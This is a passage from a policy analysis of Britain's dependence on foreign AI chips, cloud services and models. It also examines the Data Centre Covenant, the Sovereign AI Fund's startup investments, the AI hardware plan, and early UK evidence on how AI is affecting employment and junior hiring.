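Britain buys nearly all of its most advanced AI chips from abroad. Narayan told Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee in July that Britain would not be making Nvidia's chips "overnight or even over a multi-year period" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He estimated that chips make up 70% to 75% of a data centre's value. Most of the money spent on a new site in Wales or Northumberland therefore goes to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

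Narayan told the same hearing that the United States has 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table". *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), puts Britain's capacity, the most power its sites can draw, at about 2 gigawatts. Many of the companies selling services from those sites are American. In 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of what British customers spent on cloud services, which is computing rented over the internet.

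Effectively all closed frontier models are foreign. Narayan, who had just named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, said that none of the companies whose models AISI tests before release was British "from an incorporation or training point of view". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and a British minister who wanted Gemini kept on sale during a dispute would have to persuade executives in California.

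Britain does best in applications, though the foreign share is hard to measure because a British product may run on an American model. In January, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026) listed Wayve, Synthesia, Isomorphic Labs and ElevenLabs as successes. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Some public services also buy their applications from abroad. The American software company Palantir has a seven-year, £330 million contract with the NHS, according to *Dear Andy Burnham, a word about the government AI strategy*, an open letter in Computer Weekly by the former civil servant Emer Coleman.

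### If a supplier raised prices or cut Britain off

The likely effects depend on how fast a customer would notice and how easily it could go elsewhere.

| Layer | If prices rose sharply | If supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New data centres would cost more, but existing ones would be unaffected | Installed chips would run for years, but Britain could not expand or replace them |
| Cloud services | Most customers would pay, because moving large systems takes months | Records, websites and payment systems could fail within hours |
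| Frontier models | Many users could move to a rival within days or weeks | Users would fall back on weaker models, and some products would stop working until their makers rebuilt them |
| Applications | Firms would switch if they could get their data out | Damage would usually be limited to one product, but could be severe in a hospital |

Customers can switch to a competitor if a company raises its prices too far, but an order from the American government is harder to escape because it could bind Amazon, Microsoft and Google at once. In the best-known precedent, Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026). Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court as a whole.

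The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, warned that in a quarrel over Greenland, Israel or trade, Trump could shut down the British government by switching off American-owned computer systems. Matthias Bauer, a director at the European Centre for International Political Economy, is "highly sceptical" that the administration would use such a kill switch, according to a paper the House of Lords Library published in July.

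Bauer is probably right about a general shutdown, which would give every foreign customer of the American cloud companies a reason to leave. But Khan's case affected one man, and the delays to British access in 2026 affected particular models. Narrow measures like these do Washington little harm. Ministers have more reason to prepare for a useful model arriving three months late, or for an American agency asking a company to drop one British customer, than for a general shutdown.

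### The Data Centre Covenant

On Budget day Healey proposed to keep more of the country's sensitive computing in Britain. "When the NHS uses AI to treat patients, we want that data here," he told MPs, as Pye reported in *Chancellor announces review of NHS productivity and AI use* (2026). He wanted the same for data used by the armed forces, according to Chapman's *UK Budget 2026* (2026). He planned to do this through a voluntary agreement with data centre developers, which HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets out.

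The covenant contains five tests. Developers should cover the energy costs they create, invest in the surrounding area, and use power and water efficiently. They should also create jobs and favour British suppliers, including makers of AI hardware. Under the last test, security, data centres should provide reliable compute to the NHS and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and join government exercises about which essential services would get priority in a crisis.

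In return, "strategic" sites that pass will get help with planning and with connecting to the electricity grid, since developers can wait years for a connection. Ministers may reserve connections for these sites or transfer contracts from other data centre projects. In exceptional cases they may allow a site to generate its own power until the grid is ready. The Minister for AI will chair a new Ministerial Control Centre that oversees this. Chairing it gives Narayan some influence over help that the big technology companies badly want, whereas he has no such leverage when he asks them to delay a model.

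Corbett (2026) reported in *Healey keen for more UK data centres* that the Chancellor wanted to avoid the "free-for-all" that had caused a backlash in the United States. Campaigners doubt that the covenant will prevent one. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, The Ecologist, 2026). Her objection was mainly environmental, but it applies to security too, because a developer that doesn't need the government's help can ignore all five tests.

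The covenant also does little to settle who should own the data centres. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a summary of the full document, lists no condition on ownership or on which country's law governs the data. An American company could therefore qualify. Many American companies already benefit from AI Growth Zones, the five areas where the government offers data centres cheaper power and faster connections. The American investment firm Blackstone is behind the £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, while other sites have British developers, such as DataVita in Scotland. Byrne raised the benefits to American companies with Narayan in July, citing Baroness Kidron's complaint that they were getting cut-price electricity.

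Ownership matters because data stored in Britain can be subject to two countries' laws at once. British data protection law covers patient records in a Slough data centre, whoever owns the centre. If the operator is American, the US Cloud Act may also cover the records. The Act lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data that a company controls, wherever it is stored. A British cloud provider told a parliamentary inquiry that the company need not tell the customer about the demand. The provider competes with American firms, so it has an interest in emphasising the risk, but the Act's reach abroad is not in dispute.

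Ian Murray, then a minister in Kendall's department, said in March that the department had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for British government data. Seven months later Healey promised that the most sensitive data would stay "under British control". Keeping it on British soil helps, because British courts have jurisdiction over the building and severing an undersea cable can't cut it off. But that doesn't by itself give Britain sole control.

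A hospital can reduce the risk by encrypting its records and keeping the keys, so the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for storage but is harder with AI, because a model generally has to read a scan or a patient's notes to analyse them.

Ministers could still close the gap, as they have promised to define "strategic" later and publish additional criteria for such projects. Those criteria could require that British staff run the site, that the operator has no American parent company, or that public bodies hold the encryption keys. A ban on American parent companies would exclude some of the firms best able to pay for a large data centre.

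### What ministers mean by sovereign AI

In her April speech, Kendall said countries mean different things by AI sovereignty. Some want to be self-sufficient in everything from energy and chips to models and applications, while others care more about having institutions and rules that suit their national culture. She described the British version as reducing excessive dependence and becoming more resilient in areas of national priority, so that the country had more control over "the issues that matter most". In June, she shortened this to "building the best as well as using the best" in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*.

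Self-sufficiency would protect Britain against foreign orders, price rises and shortages, but it would be very expensive. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the 6 GW that the government wants by 2030 would cost at least $300 billion, more than 300 times the AI package in the Budget. Narayan's estimate of the chips' share implies that over $200 billion of that would go to foreign manufacturers. To be fully independent, Britain would also have to build its own chip factories and train a frontier model. Until these were ready, British hospitals and soldiers would either use worse AI than other countries had or keep buying from abroad.

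Controlling selected layers is much cheaper. A government could, for example, pay for secure data centres and a few specialised models, and buy everything else. This would protect the chosen services from being cut off, provided ministers chose well and the protected layer didn't depend on an unprotected one. An order against Amazon could still cut off a British medical model that runs only on Amazon's servers.

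Narayan's definition of sovereignty is the least demanding. In the interview Eastern Eye reported, he said the aim was to use global technology "on your terms" rather than to be completely independent. He told Byrne's committee that a sovereign country can get the inputs it needs and can shape the technology according to its values. By this definition, a country could import almost everything and still be sovereign, as long as its suppliers could not easily refuse it.

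Byrne had opened that part of the hearing with a Financial Times report that Burnham's incoming team was worried about a "US-centric model". Coleman's open letter quotes the team's harsher verdict that courting American technology companies had been a "geopolitical failure". Narayan declined to predict what the new prime minister would do. He said that he and Kendall had already moved the focus from big technology companies to small ones. When Byrne asked how Britain could make itself less exposed to the United States, Narayan described a "ladder" with three steps:

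- **Get enough of what Britain can't make.** He said he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to the UK, which he called the largest deployment in Europe.
- **Buy from more than one supplier.** He had met the chip companies Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, as well as British ones.
- **Build "full-fat British" technology in chosen areas.** These include chips for running finished models, AI for science, and applications in health and cyber security.

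The chips in the first step protect Britain because they would keep working if Washington later stopped exports. The second step offers less protection than it seems to, because Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova are all American companies. Buying from them would help if Nvidia raised its prices or ran short, but not if the US government restricted all four. Only the third step, or a supplier in another allied country, addresses that risk, and the third step is the slowest and least certain to work.

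Another committee member, the Liberal Democrat Charlie Maynard, pressed Narayan on safety. Maynard said Britain was relying on "the good graces of the Americans" to get their models right, and asked whether ministers could stop those models from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan replied, adding that Britain could not stop Chinese ones either. He called AISI's access "very tenuous" and accepted that having none of the leading companies in Britain limited what ministers could do.

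### Whether it matters to be a customer

Most countries import aircraft and medicines without thinking that the seller controls them. Kendall made a similar argument in January. She wanted Britain to win the race to adopt AI, and said it should not try to outdo the United States or China in building data centres. She argued that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were often those that used them most widely, whoever had invented them. The OECD's productivity estimates also support her argument.

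Buying AI rather than building it also spares Britain a large gamble, because a buyer can switch to the best model on sale. If Britain spent £20 billion on a national model and it fell behind within a year, taxpayers would have lost the money and civil servants might feel obliged to use the model anyway. Narayan seems to accept this for language models, since he told the committee that he was not trying to spend large amounts of public money building a frontier one.

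The argument depends on competition, which is stronger between AI models than between the companies that supply their computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Google and Amazon. Both own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A firm that switches from Gemini to Claude may therefore still be paying Google indirectly. Switching can also be difficult. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told Byrne's committee that firms were afraid of getting locked into a product. He wanted technology companies to make their products work together.

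The gains from adoption may have been small so far. Coleman cites a survey of more than 6,000 executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia, in which nearly nine in ten firms said AI had made no difference to their productivity or employment over the previous three years. McDougall described adoption as widespread but often shallow. The survey mostly covers older and weaker models, so it is a poor guide to the next three years. Firms that have gained little from AI would lose little if it were cut off. Dependence becomes more dangerous as adoption succeeds, because a company that has reorganised its accounts department around an AI agent can't easily go back.

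That is the main security argument against being only a customer, and it is strongest for services that must run without interruption. Kendall argues for adoption but made an exception for defence, finance and health, where she said AI was too important to "depend entirely on other countries". HM Treasury says in the covenant that chips and data centres may become scarce worldwide. If that happened, American companies might serve American customers first, even if no one ordered them to.

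Dependence on foreign AI can weaken Britain's bargaining power even without a crisis. By December, it had become part of Jonathan Reynolds's case against a British AI law, although nobody had publicly threatened to withdraw anything in response to one. For a government that wants to restrain technology companies, losing bargaining power matters more than a higher bill.

Buying AI from abroad is therefore acceptable for most of the economy. A law firm that loses its preferred model for a month can switch to another with some inconvenience. Dependence is much harder to justify for hospitals, the armed forces and the payment system, and it was hard to justify for AISI when it lost early access to new models for 17 days. In July, the Council for Science and Technology asked ministers to decide where Britain needs its own capability. Ministers put off part of that decision when they published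 a covenant that doesn't define "strategic".

### What a country of Britain's size can change

Britain has the most control over where data centres go, since its own ministers and regulators govern planning and the grid. Even so, the covenant's target of 6 GW of capacity for AI alone by 2030 is very ambitious, since the country now has 2 GW for data centres of every kind. Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that their consumption may quadruple by 2030, to about a tenth of the country's current total use.

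Developers have announced or planned at least 6 GW of data centre capacity in Scotland alone, according to Alexander. But only 13% of planned British capacity was under construction in October, and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant, according to research by Science Works reported in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026). Microsoft had already withdrawn from a large project in Essex with the British company Nscale after delays in getting power.

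Will Stone, who contributed to the research, concluded that demand for compute in Britain might also be low. Price is a likely reason. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. A company that doesn't need to keep its data in Britain will often do better to rent a server in Texas. Faster grid connections can't solve that problem, but steady demand from the NHS and the armed forces might make some sites worth building.

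Britain has far less control over chips and frontier models. It could gain some influence by making a part that everyone else needs. Kendall's best example was Arm, the Cambridge company behind the world's most widely used processor designs. But Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, so British ministers can't simply use Arm to bargain with other countries. Kendall also wanted to invest jointly with other "middle powers", such as Germany, Canada and Japan. Such a group would be a more important customer than Britain alone, and harder for Washington to single out.

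Essential services can protect themselves more cheaply. A hospital, for example, could keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a backup in case its usual supplier became unavailable. The backup would probably be weaker, and some of the most capable open models are Chinese, so specialists would have to check it carefully before doctors relied on it.

Public bodies can also write better contracts that require suppliers to give long notice before withdrawing a service, return data in a form a competitor can use, and let the public body hold its own encryption keys. A contract will not stop a supplier from obeying an order from its government, but it can give a hospital time to switch to another supplier. The emergency exercises in the covenant could usefully test how much time the hospital needs, by switching off the American model for a day and seeing which wards can still work.

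## How public money is meant to build British AI companies and chips

Ministers hope that buying shares in young AI companies, and becoming their first big customer, will create British suppliers that a hospital could use if it lost a foreign one. They are also paying to train more chip designers. Most of these schemes are older than the October Budget, which added £138 million to them.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

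Ministers announced the £500 million fund in March, in the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'*, and launched it on 16 April. Its chair, James Wise, is also a partner at Balderton, a London venture capital firm, so he knows how startups raise money. But the fund will need firm rules for any company in which Balderton has an interest.

Startups usually raise money in rounds, selling a batch of new shares each time. The fund joins a round alongside private investors and pays the market price. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* says each investment is between £1 million and £10 million, while Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, put the upper limit at £20 million. The fund does not comment on what it pays for individual stakes, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. That makes it hard for Parliament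 to judge whether the state got a good price, though private investors often keep such figures to themselves too.

The state makes money if the shares rise in value. For example, the fund might pay £10 million for a tenth of a company that then raises money three more times, each time issuing new shares that make up a fifth of the new total. If the fund buys no more shares, its stake falls from 10% to about 5%. That stake could be worth far more than £10 million, but it would give the fund little influence over shareholder votes.

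The fund's staff have delegated authority to approve deals. Some venture capitalists had predicted that a state fund would be slow and bureaucratic. Wise replied at the launch that the team had met one company's founders on a Monday, carried out due diligence on the Tuesday and made its decision on the Wednesday, as Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026) reports. A day is very little time to check a company's accounts, technology and contracts. Private co-investors make their own checks, which gives taxpayers some protection, but investors can also persuade each other to make a bad deal.

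The fund also offers things that private investors can't. It will pay for ten fast-tracked visas for a company's research staff, and it gives some startups free use of public supercomputers. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) lists six companies that received more than 3 million GPU hours between them (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one AI chip), worth an estimated £14 million. At that rate, the maximum of 1 million hours for a single company is worth nearly £5 million, as much as some of the fund's investments. In return, some of these companies must offer the fund the chance to make future investments before they turn to others.

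The companies are using the computing power to train AI models, and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* tells them to comply with British copyright law. Their systems are smaller or more specialised than frontier models, but the projects support John Buyers's view that Narayan overstated how much of a barrier copyright law is to training AI in Britain.

### Callosum, the first investment

Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg founded Callosum in Cambridge, and it now has its headquarters in London. Its software divides AI work among different kinds of chip, picking a suitable model and chip for each task. Most large AI data centres use thousands of identical chips, usually Nvidia's, although part of a job might run just as well on something cheaper. If the software works well, customers will find it easier to try chips from new suppliers, which could also help British chip designers.

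Callosum raised its first $10.25 million in February, in a round led by the European investor Plural, according to The Next Web's *Callosum raises $10.25 million to challenge entrenched AI compute models* (2026). In April the fund announced it would invest an undisclosed amount. The company then raised $100 million (£73.5 million) in August. UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to redefine how humanity computes* (2026) names Atomico as the lead investor and the fund as another investor.

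The August round made the fund's April commitment official, according to the venture firm AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round*. The deal was completed four months after the announcement, so Wise's story about speed describes how fast the fund can decide rather than how fast a company gets its money. If the fund invested £5 million to £10 million, its usual range according to Tech.eu, it supplied between 7% and 14% of the round and would own a smaller share of the company.

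Callosum also received computing time, technical support and help with recruitment, according to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The plan describes the company's software as suited to a supercomputer that the government intends to build from several kinds of chip. The state may therefore become Callosum's customer as well as its shareholder.

### If a foreign buyer made an offer

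If an American cloud company offered £1 billion for Callosum, the fund's stake of a few per cent would not normally be enough to stop the sale. Venture capital firms eventually have to sell their shares to repay their own investors, and a good price would probably persuade them to sell. The Treasury would get its share of the £1 billion, but Britain would lose control of the company.

The fund could protect itself by negotiating a veto over a sale, or a promise to keep research in Britain. *State capital meets supercomputing*, an April note by the law firm Bristows, said that other national funds often seek such promises, but that it was not yet clear what Sovereign AI would ask for. The fund's announcement of the Callosum investment mentions no such condition. Conditions also have drawbacks, because private investors will pay less for shares they may not be free to sell, and the best founders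 can raise money from someone who asks for fewer promises.

Separately, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the sale of a company or attach conditions to it. Buyers must notify the government before they take over companies in certain sensitive fields, and ministers can review other deals too. In 2022 ministers used the Act to make Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, sell most of a chip factory in Newport.

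But ministers can intervene under the Act only to protect national security, so wanting to keep jobs and profits in Britain is not enough. The security case against an American company buying scheduling software would be much harder to make than the case against a Chinese-owned chip factory. In 2024 ministers did not stop Japan's SoftBank from buying Graphcore, a Bristol company that had tried to compete with Nvidia. They would have a better chance of imposing conditions on a sale of Callosum than of blocking it, for instance by requiring the buyer to keep supporting the public supercomputer.

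Callosum's engineers might stay in London whoever owned the company, because a buyer would want their expertise and many would not want to move. Google kept DeepMind in London after buying it, so Britain still has the jobs and the tax on the salaries, but not control of the company.

Public research money may offer another way to keep companies in Britain. Ian Chapman, who runs UK Research and Innovation, told a conference of investors that the agency's intellectual property terms were unusually liberal among G7 research funders. Business Quarter's *UKRI reviews spinout intellectual property terms* (2026) reports that the agency is reviewing these terms because of concern about university companies that move or list their shares abroad. Tougher terms could require a company to repay a grant if it left, but would not affect companies that had never taken the agency's money.

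### Contracts for new AI products

Many startups struggle to win public contracts because public bodies want suppliers with a long record and plenty of cash, which new companies lack. The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which Healey launched on 31 August, offers up to £100 million of contracts to get round this. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* explains how the scheme works.

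A government department first describes a problem. Startups and other small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK then propose solutions, and the fund's staff, the department and independent experts judge the proposals against published criteria. The winners build a version that the department can test in real conditions, and they may receive part of the money in advance. The state takes no shares in the companies, and they keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product to anyone.

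The first four competitions cover NHS productivity, defence, more efficient computing, and the security of AI agents. Callosum's software would suit the competition on efficient computing. The one on agent security is the most relevant to Narayan's warning. The National Cyber Security Centre wants tools that help an organisation judge how risky an agent is in a particular job, and then limit the risk. A hospital with such a tool could reject an unsafe product on good evidence.

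The Budget added £60 million for the scheme, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). If that comes on top of the original sum, the total is £160 million, which is still only about 0.04% of the almost £400 billion the government spends on procurement each year. The scheme has the same main weakness as the National Cyber Shield's challenge fund. It pays for a demonstration, but a hospital that wants to keep using the software may have to pay for it from its own budget.

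### The advance market commitment

A chip designer has a harder problem than a software company because it must spend heavily for years before it has anything to sell. Investors are reluctant to fund this work without knowing that someone will buy the chip. An advance market commitment is meant to reassure them with a buyer's promise to purchase a product once it meets a set standard. The company then has a likely customer, and the buyer does not pay if the product falls short.

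In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Narayan (2025) promised to spend up to £100 million on British AI chips for public supercomputers. Companies would first have to pass due diligence and reach a performance benchmark. In June, ministers raised the sum to £150 million, for chips designed for inference (running a model after it has been trained). In *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*, Stan (2026) presented the purchases as a way to stop chip companies from leaving for the United States.

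The contracts were due in the summer, but ministers announced them on 6 December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai will share £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Lumai, which came out of Oxford University research, does part of its computing with light to save energy. The department expects the contracts to create 450 jobs, or £326,000 a job, though the money also buys computers that researchers and AISI can use.

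The benchmark is the hardest part to get right. Officials must set it high enough to exclude poor chips, but if no company can meet it, investors will learn to ignore the promise. Nvidia keeps improving its products, so a chip that looks excellent in 2026 may be ordinary by the time the new supercomputer is running. Scientists will also have to adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware, which they may not bother to do if Nvidia chips are available in the same building.

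The government is also a shareholder in two of the three winners. The fund invested in OLIX in August and in Fractile on 11 November, less than four weeks before Fractile won its contract. Combining investment with contracts makes sense because a company with a customer is a safer investment. But officials may find it harder to reject a disappointing chip if that would reduce the value of the state's shares. Lumai's contract is some evidence against favouritism, because the department did not list Lumai among the fund's investments.

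British chips would not end Britain's dependence on foreign hardware. The hardware plan acknowledges that a few places dominate the most advanced chip manufacturing, so foreign factories will probably make many of the chips that British companies design. If those factories stopped supplying Britain, Fractile would be in much the same position as Nvidia's British customers.

Britain could still gain influence over the big AI companies if they came to need a British product. The plan aims to show new hardware to frontier labs and the largest cloud companies. If it succeeds, British firms would sell faster, cheaper chips to some of the companies that Narayan says must not "let rip", making their models cheaper to run. Ministers could control some of these sales, because certain chip exports need a government licence. But refusing a licence would immediately hurt the British seller, and the American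 buyer could go back to Nvidia.

### The £1.1 billion hardware plan

Liz Kendall published the wider hardware plan on 8 June. Its parts add up to a little over £1.1 billion.

| Part of the plan | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | £750m | A machine that combines several kinds of chip, including £400m of specialised chips |
| Venture fund | Up to £150m | Shares in young hardware companies |
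| Innovation | £120m | Prototypes, research and a laboratory for testing new chips |
| Skills | £80m | Student bursaries, teaching and doctoral training |
| Hardware security | £18m | Research on chips that are harder to attack |
| **Total** | **£1,118m** | |

The £150 million advance market commitment is part of the £400 million for specialised chips, which is part of the supercomputer's £750 million, so adding the three figures together would count some of the money three times. Koopman (2026) reported in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* that the supercomputer should be in use by 2030.

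British companies will not get all of the £750 million. They can compete for the other £250 million of specialised chips, but the plan does not reserve it for them. The remaining £350 million pays for the rest of the machine, and much of it will probably go to foreign suppliers. This is reasonable if the aim is to give scientists the best computer for the money, but it means that two-thirds of the money in a plan for British hardware will be spent on one machine with many foreign parts.

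The other items support a company at earlier and later stages. A team with a new idea can apply for a grant to build a prototype chip. It can then run real AI work on the chip at the Scaling Inference Lab and show the results to possible customers. The research agency ARIA set up the lab with £50 million, and the plan adds at least £20 million. The company's first sale may be of chips for the public supercomputer, and the venture fund can help pay for growth.

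Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will run that fund and open its first office outside the United States. The state-owned British Business Bank is providing up to £150 million, its largest commitment to any fund. Playground has the knowledge of the hardware business that British startups need, but its best contacts are presumably in California, where the startups' most likely buyers are too.

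### Edinburgh and Manchester

Britain may be short of 10,400 semiconductor workers by 2030, according to an estimate in the hardware plan. The plan increases undergraduate bursaries from 300 in 2025–26 to 500 in 2027–28 and funds extra support for 500 doctoral students. These numbers are small compared with the shortage, though a few excellent chip designers can make a big difference to a startup.

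The Budget added £18 million for the UK Advanced Chip Design Academy, separate from the £18 million for hardware security. Themis Prodromakis, an engineering professor, will lead it, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*. Researchers from across the country will be able to use commercial design software there and have their designs made into chips and tested. A design that works in simulation can fail as a physical chip, and few university departments can afford to make and test their own. HM Treasury also announced an AI Centre of Excellence in Manchester to develop talent.

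The academy gives Britain trained people and perhaps some new companies. It cannot control where those people work afterwards, and an American chip company could hire them the following year. Its budget is also far too small to bring a leading AI chip to market. Fractile raised over £500 million from investors in November alone.

### The £20 billion request and the Anthropic share sale

On 28 September, senior figures from companies including BT, Leonardo and HPE asked Burnham and Narayan for a much larger effort. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that they wanted more than £20 billion over five years for computing, data centres, energy and government procurement. They also called for a national plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy backed by all the main parties.

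Cosine, one of the six companies that received free computing from the fund, coordinated the letter. It makes AI systems that run entirely inside a customer's own network, and a large sovereign AI programme would bring it business. Several other signatories work for foreign groups, including HPE of the US and Leonardo of Italy, so a good part of the £20 billion could have ended up abroad.

As another measure of scale, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November share offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The table converts dollars at about $1.36 to the pound, the rate in UKTN's August report on Callosum.

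| | In pounds | In dollars | Compared with the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, with the Budget's £60m | £560m | $762m | – |
| Fractile's November round | Over £500m | Over $680m | About nine-tenths |
| The executives' request | Over £20bn | Over $27bn | At least 36 times |
| Anthropic's share offering | £60bn | $81bn | 106 times |

A fund of this size is too small to pay for a British competitor to Anthropic. Even the executives' £20 billion would be only a third of what Anthropic raised in one share sale. A British company that reached the frontier would have to raise most of its money from private investors, many of them foreign.

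However, the fund does not aim to build a frontier model, so the comparison is a poor measure of whether it can do its job. A company with 15 employees needs far less than £60 billion, and £560 million would pay for 56 investments of £10 million each. British AI companies raised $7.9 billion (about £5.8 billion) of venture capital last year, according to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). The whole fund equals just under a tenth of that, which is enough to matter to the companies it chooses but not enough to change how the industry as a whole is financed.

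### Too small, or spread too thin?

Wise responds to the complaint about size by saying that an early investment can change a company's course, and that the fund will introduce founders to larger investors when they need more money. Ministers can also point to the state-owned British Business Bank, which invested £40 million in the quantum computing company Quantum Motion in May, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026). Three pension funds have backed a new investment partnership run by the bank, and the government hopes that pension reform will bring in more investment.

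Fractile is a test of this answer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), the November round valued the company at over £5 billion, and the other investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. If the fund paid £20 million, the highest limit reported, it bought at most 0.4% of the company. Fractile had also raised £165 million in May, so it already had willing investors. The government invested late, and its contract to buy Fractile's chips probably matters more than its shares.

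A watchdog complained in October that the government was "far too cautious" and should take greater risks to back British startups (Koopman, 2026, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*). Taking more risk would mean investing earlier, in companies that private investors had turned down. Many of these would fail, and ministers would have to defend the losses in Parliament. Buying a small stake in a £5 billion company is much safer politically but adds less to what the market would have done anyway.

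The fund's stated priorities give some support to the criticism that it is spread too thin. It began with five priority areas, including computing, medicine and AI safety. The Budget added a sixth, physical and industrial AI, which covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. If the fund divided its £560 million equally, each area would get about £93 million.

Sovereign AI replies that Britain doesn't need every layer of the technology and should build a "sovereign edge" in fields where it can lead. Its investments so far are more concentrated than its list of fields. Callosum, OLIX and Fractile all work on computing, which the hardware plan made a priority for the fund. In November the fund moved into autonomous defence systems by investing in Agon, as described in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). Each new field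 will make it harder for a small team to judge which companies are good.

Some think an edge is not enough. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued after Washington's restrictions this summer that Britain could not rely on allies and had to build more of a full technology stack. Given what self-sufficiency would cost, the fund's approach is more realistic, as long as ministers accept that Britain will remain largely as dependent on foreign models as it is now.

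The fund has less control over energy costs. Ministers have announced electricity discounts for eligible technology manufacturers, which may help a company that makes chip components. The discounts do much less for a startup whose main expense is renting servers, because its cloud supplier passes on the price of British power. Free time on a public supercomputer protects a company from that price until the allocation runs out. The company may well then move its computing abroad, even if it keeps its headquarters in London.

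## What the government promises workers whose jobs AI may change

In his October speech at Imperial College, Narayan promised that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". He based the promise on a lesson from the Industrial Revolution. By his account, Parliament's laws to protect children in mills and factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with only four inspectors at first. He said this modest beginning established an important principle, that government must protect the people harmed by new technology.

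The comparison supports his argument that a law needs officials who can enforce it. Before 1833 Parliament had relied largely on local magistrates, some of whom were friendly with the mill owners. But the inspectors also had a law to enforce, the Factory Act of 1833, which limited the hours children could work in textile mills and let the inspectors enter a mill to check. The October package gives no official a similar right to enter an office and ask how the employer uses AI.

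The comparison is weaker for people who lose their jobs. The inspectors protected children in the mills but did nothing for the handloom weavers, many of whom worked at home and lost their living to the power loom. A programmer replaced by AI has more in common with the weavers. Inspectors also cannot observe an employer's decision not to advertise a job the way they could observe a child working at a machine.

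AI may also affect different workers from those earlier machines replaced. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to rate how far AI could do the tasks in British jobs. On average, managers, professionals and technical workers in the highest skill group were at the 69th percentile of exposure, while machine operatives, customer service staff and workers in elementary jobs were at the 14th. A high score means AI could do or help with much of the work, so a lawyer may become more productive rather than unemployed.

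### What British data show so far

In July Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that British data showed "no signs of net job loss" from AI, and no systematic pattern by age, gender or region. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, called the evidence on whether AI was reducing employment "quite inconclusive".

The claim about total jobs holds up fairly well. In April the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found no clear sign of large-scale displacement, according to Workplace Insight's *AI has yet to have any significant impact on UK employment levels*. The centre later repeated its analysis with official survey data for April 2025 to March 2026. The occupations most exposed to AI had added a small number of jobs, as it explained in British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*

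Narayan's claim about age is harder to defend, because the evidence on hiring looks worse than the evidence on employment. *Canaries in the column?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, ranked 26 British occupations by exposure to AI and by the change in online job adverts. Adverts tended to fall most where exposure was highest, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.70, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The exposure score also matched what businesses said in surveys about their use of AI.

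The correlation is strong, but it is based on only 26 occupations and cannot show that AI caused the fall. Software companies, for example, may have overhired during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose.

Studies of individual firms have produced similar findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites British research which found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. *UK's 8 Million AI-Exposed Jobs*, from the website Can Robots Take My Job, cites a King's College London study in which employment fell by 4.5% at exposed firms and by 5.8% in their junior jobs. Customer-facing roles increased slightly. The website is written to persuade readers that displacement has begun, so its summary should be read with some caution.

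Young people seem to be having a harder time getting hired in several countries. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the junior share of new hires in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Entry-level hires fell by 14% to 29%, while senior hires rose by 5% to 21%. These similar changes suggest a common cause. Researchers have tended to assume it was generative AI, but home working also spread in all four countries after 2019, and a company may hesitate to hire a beginner if nobody is in the office to train them.

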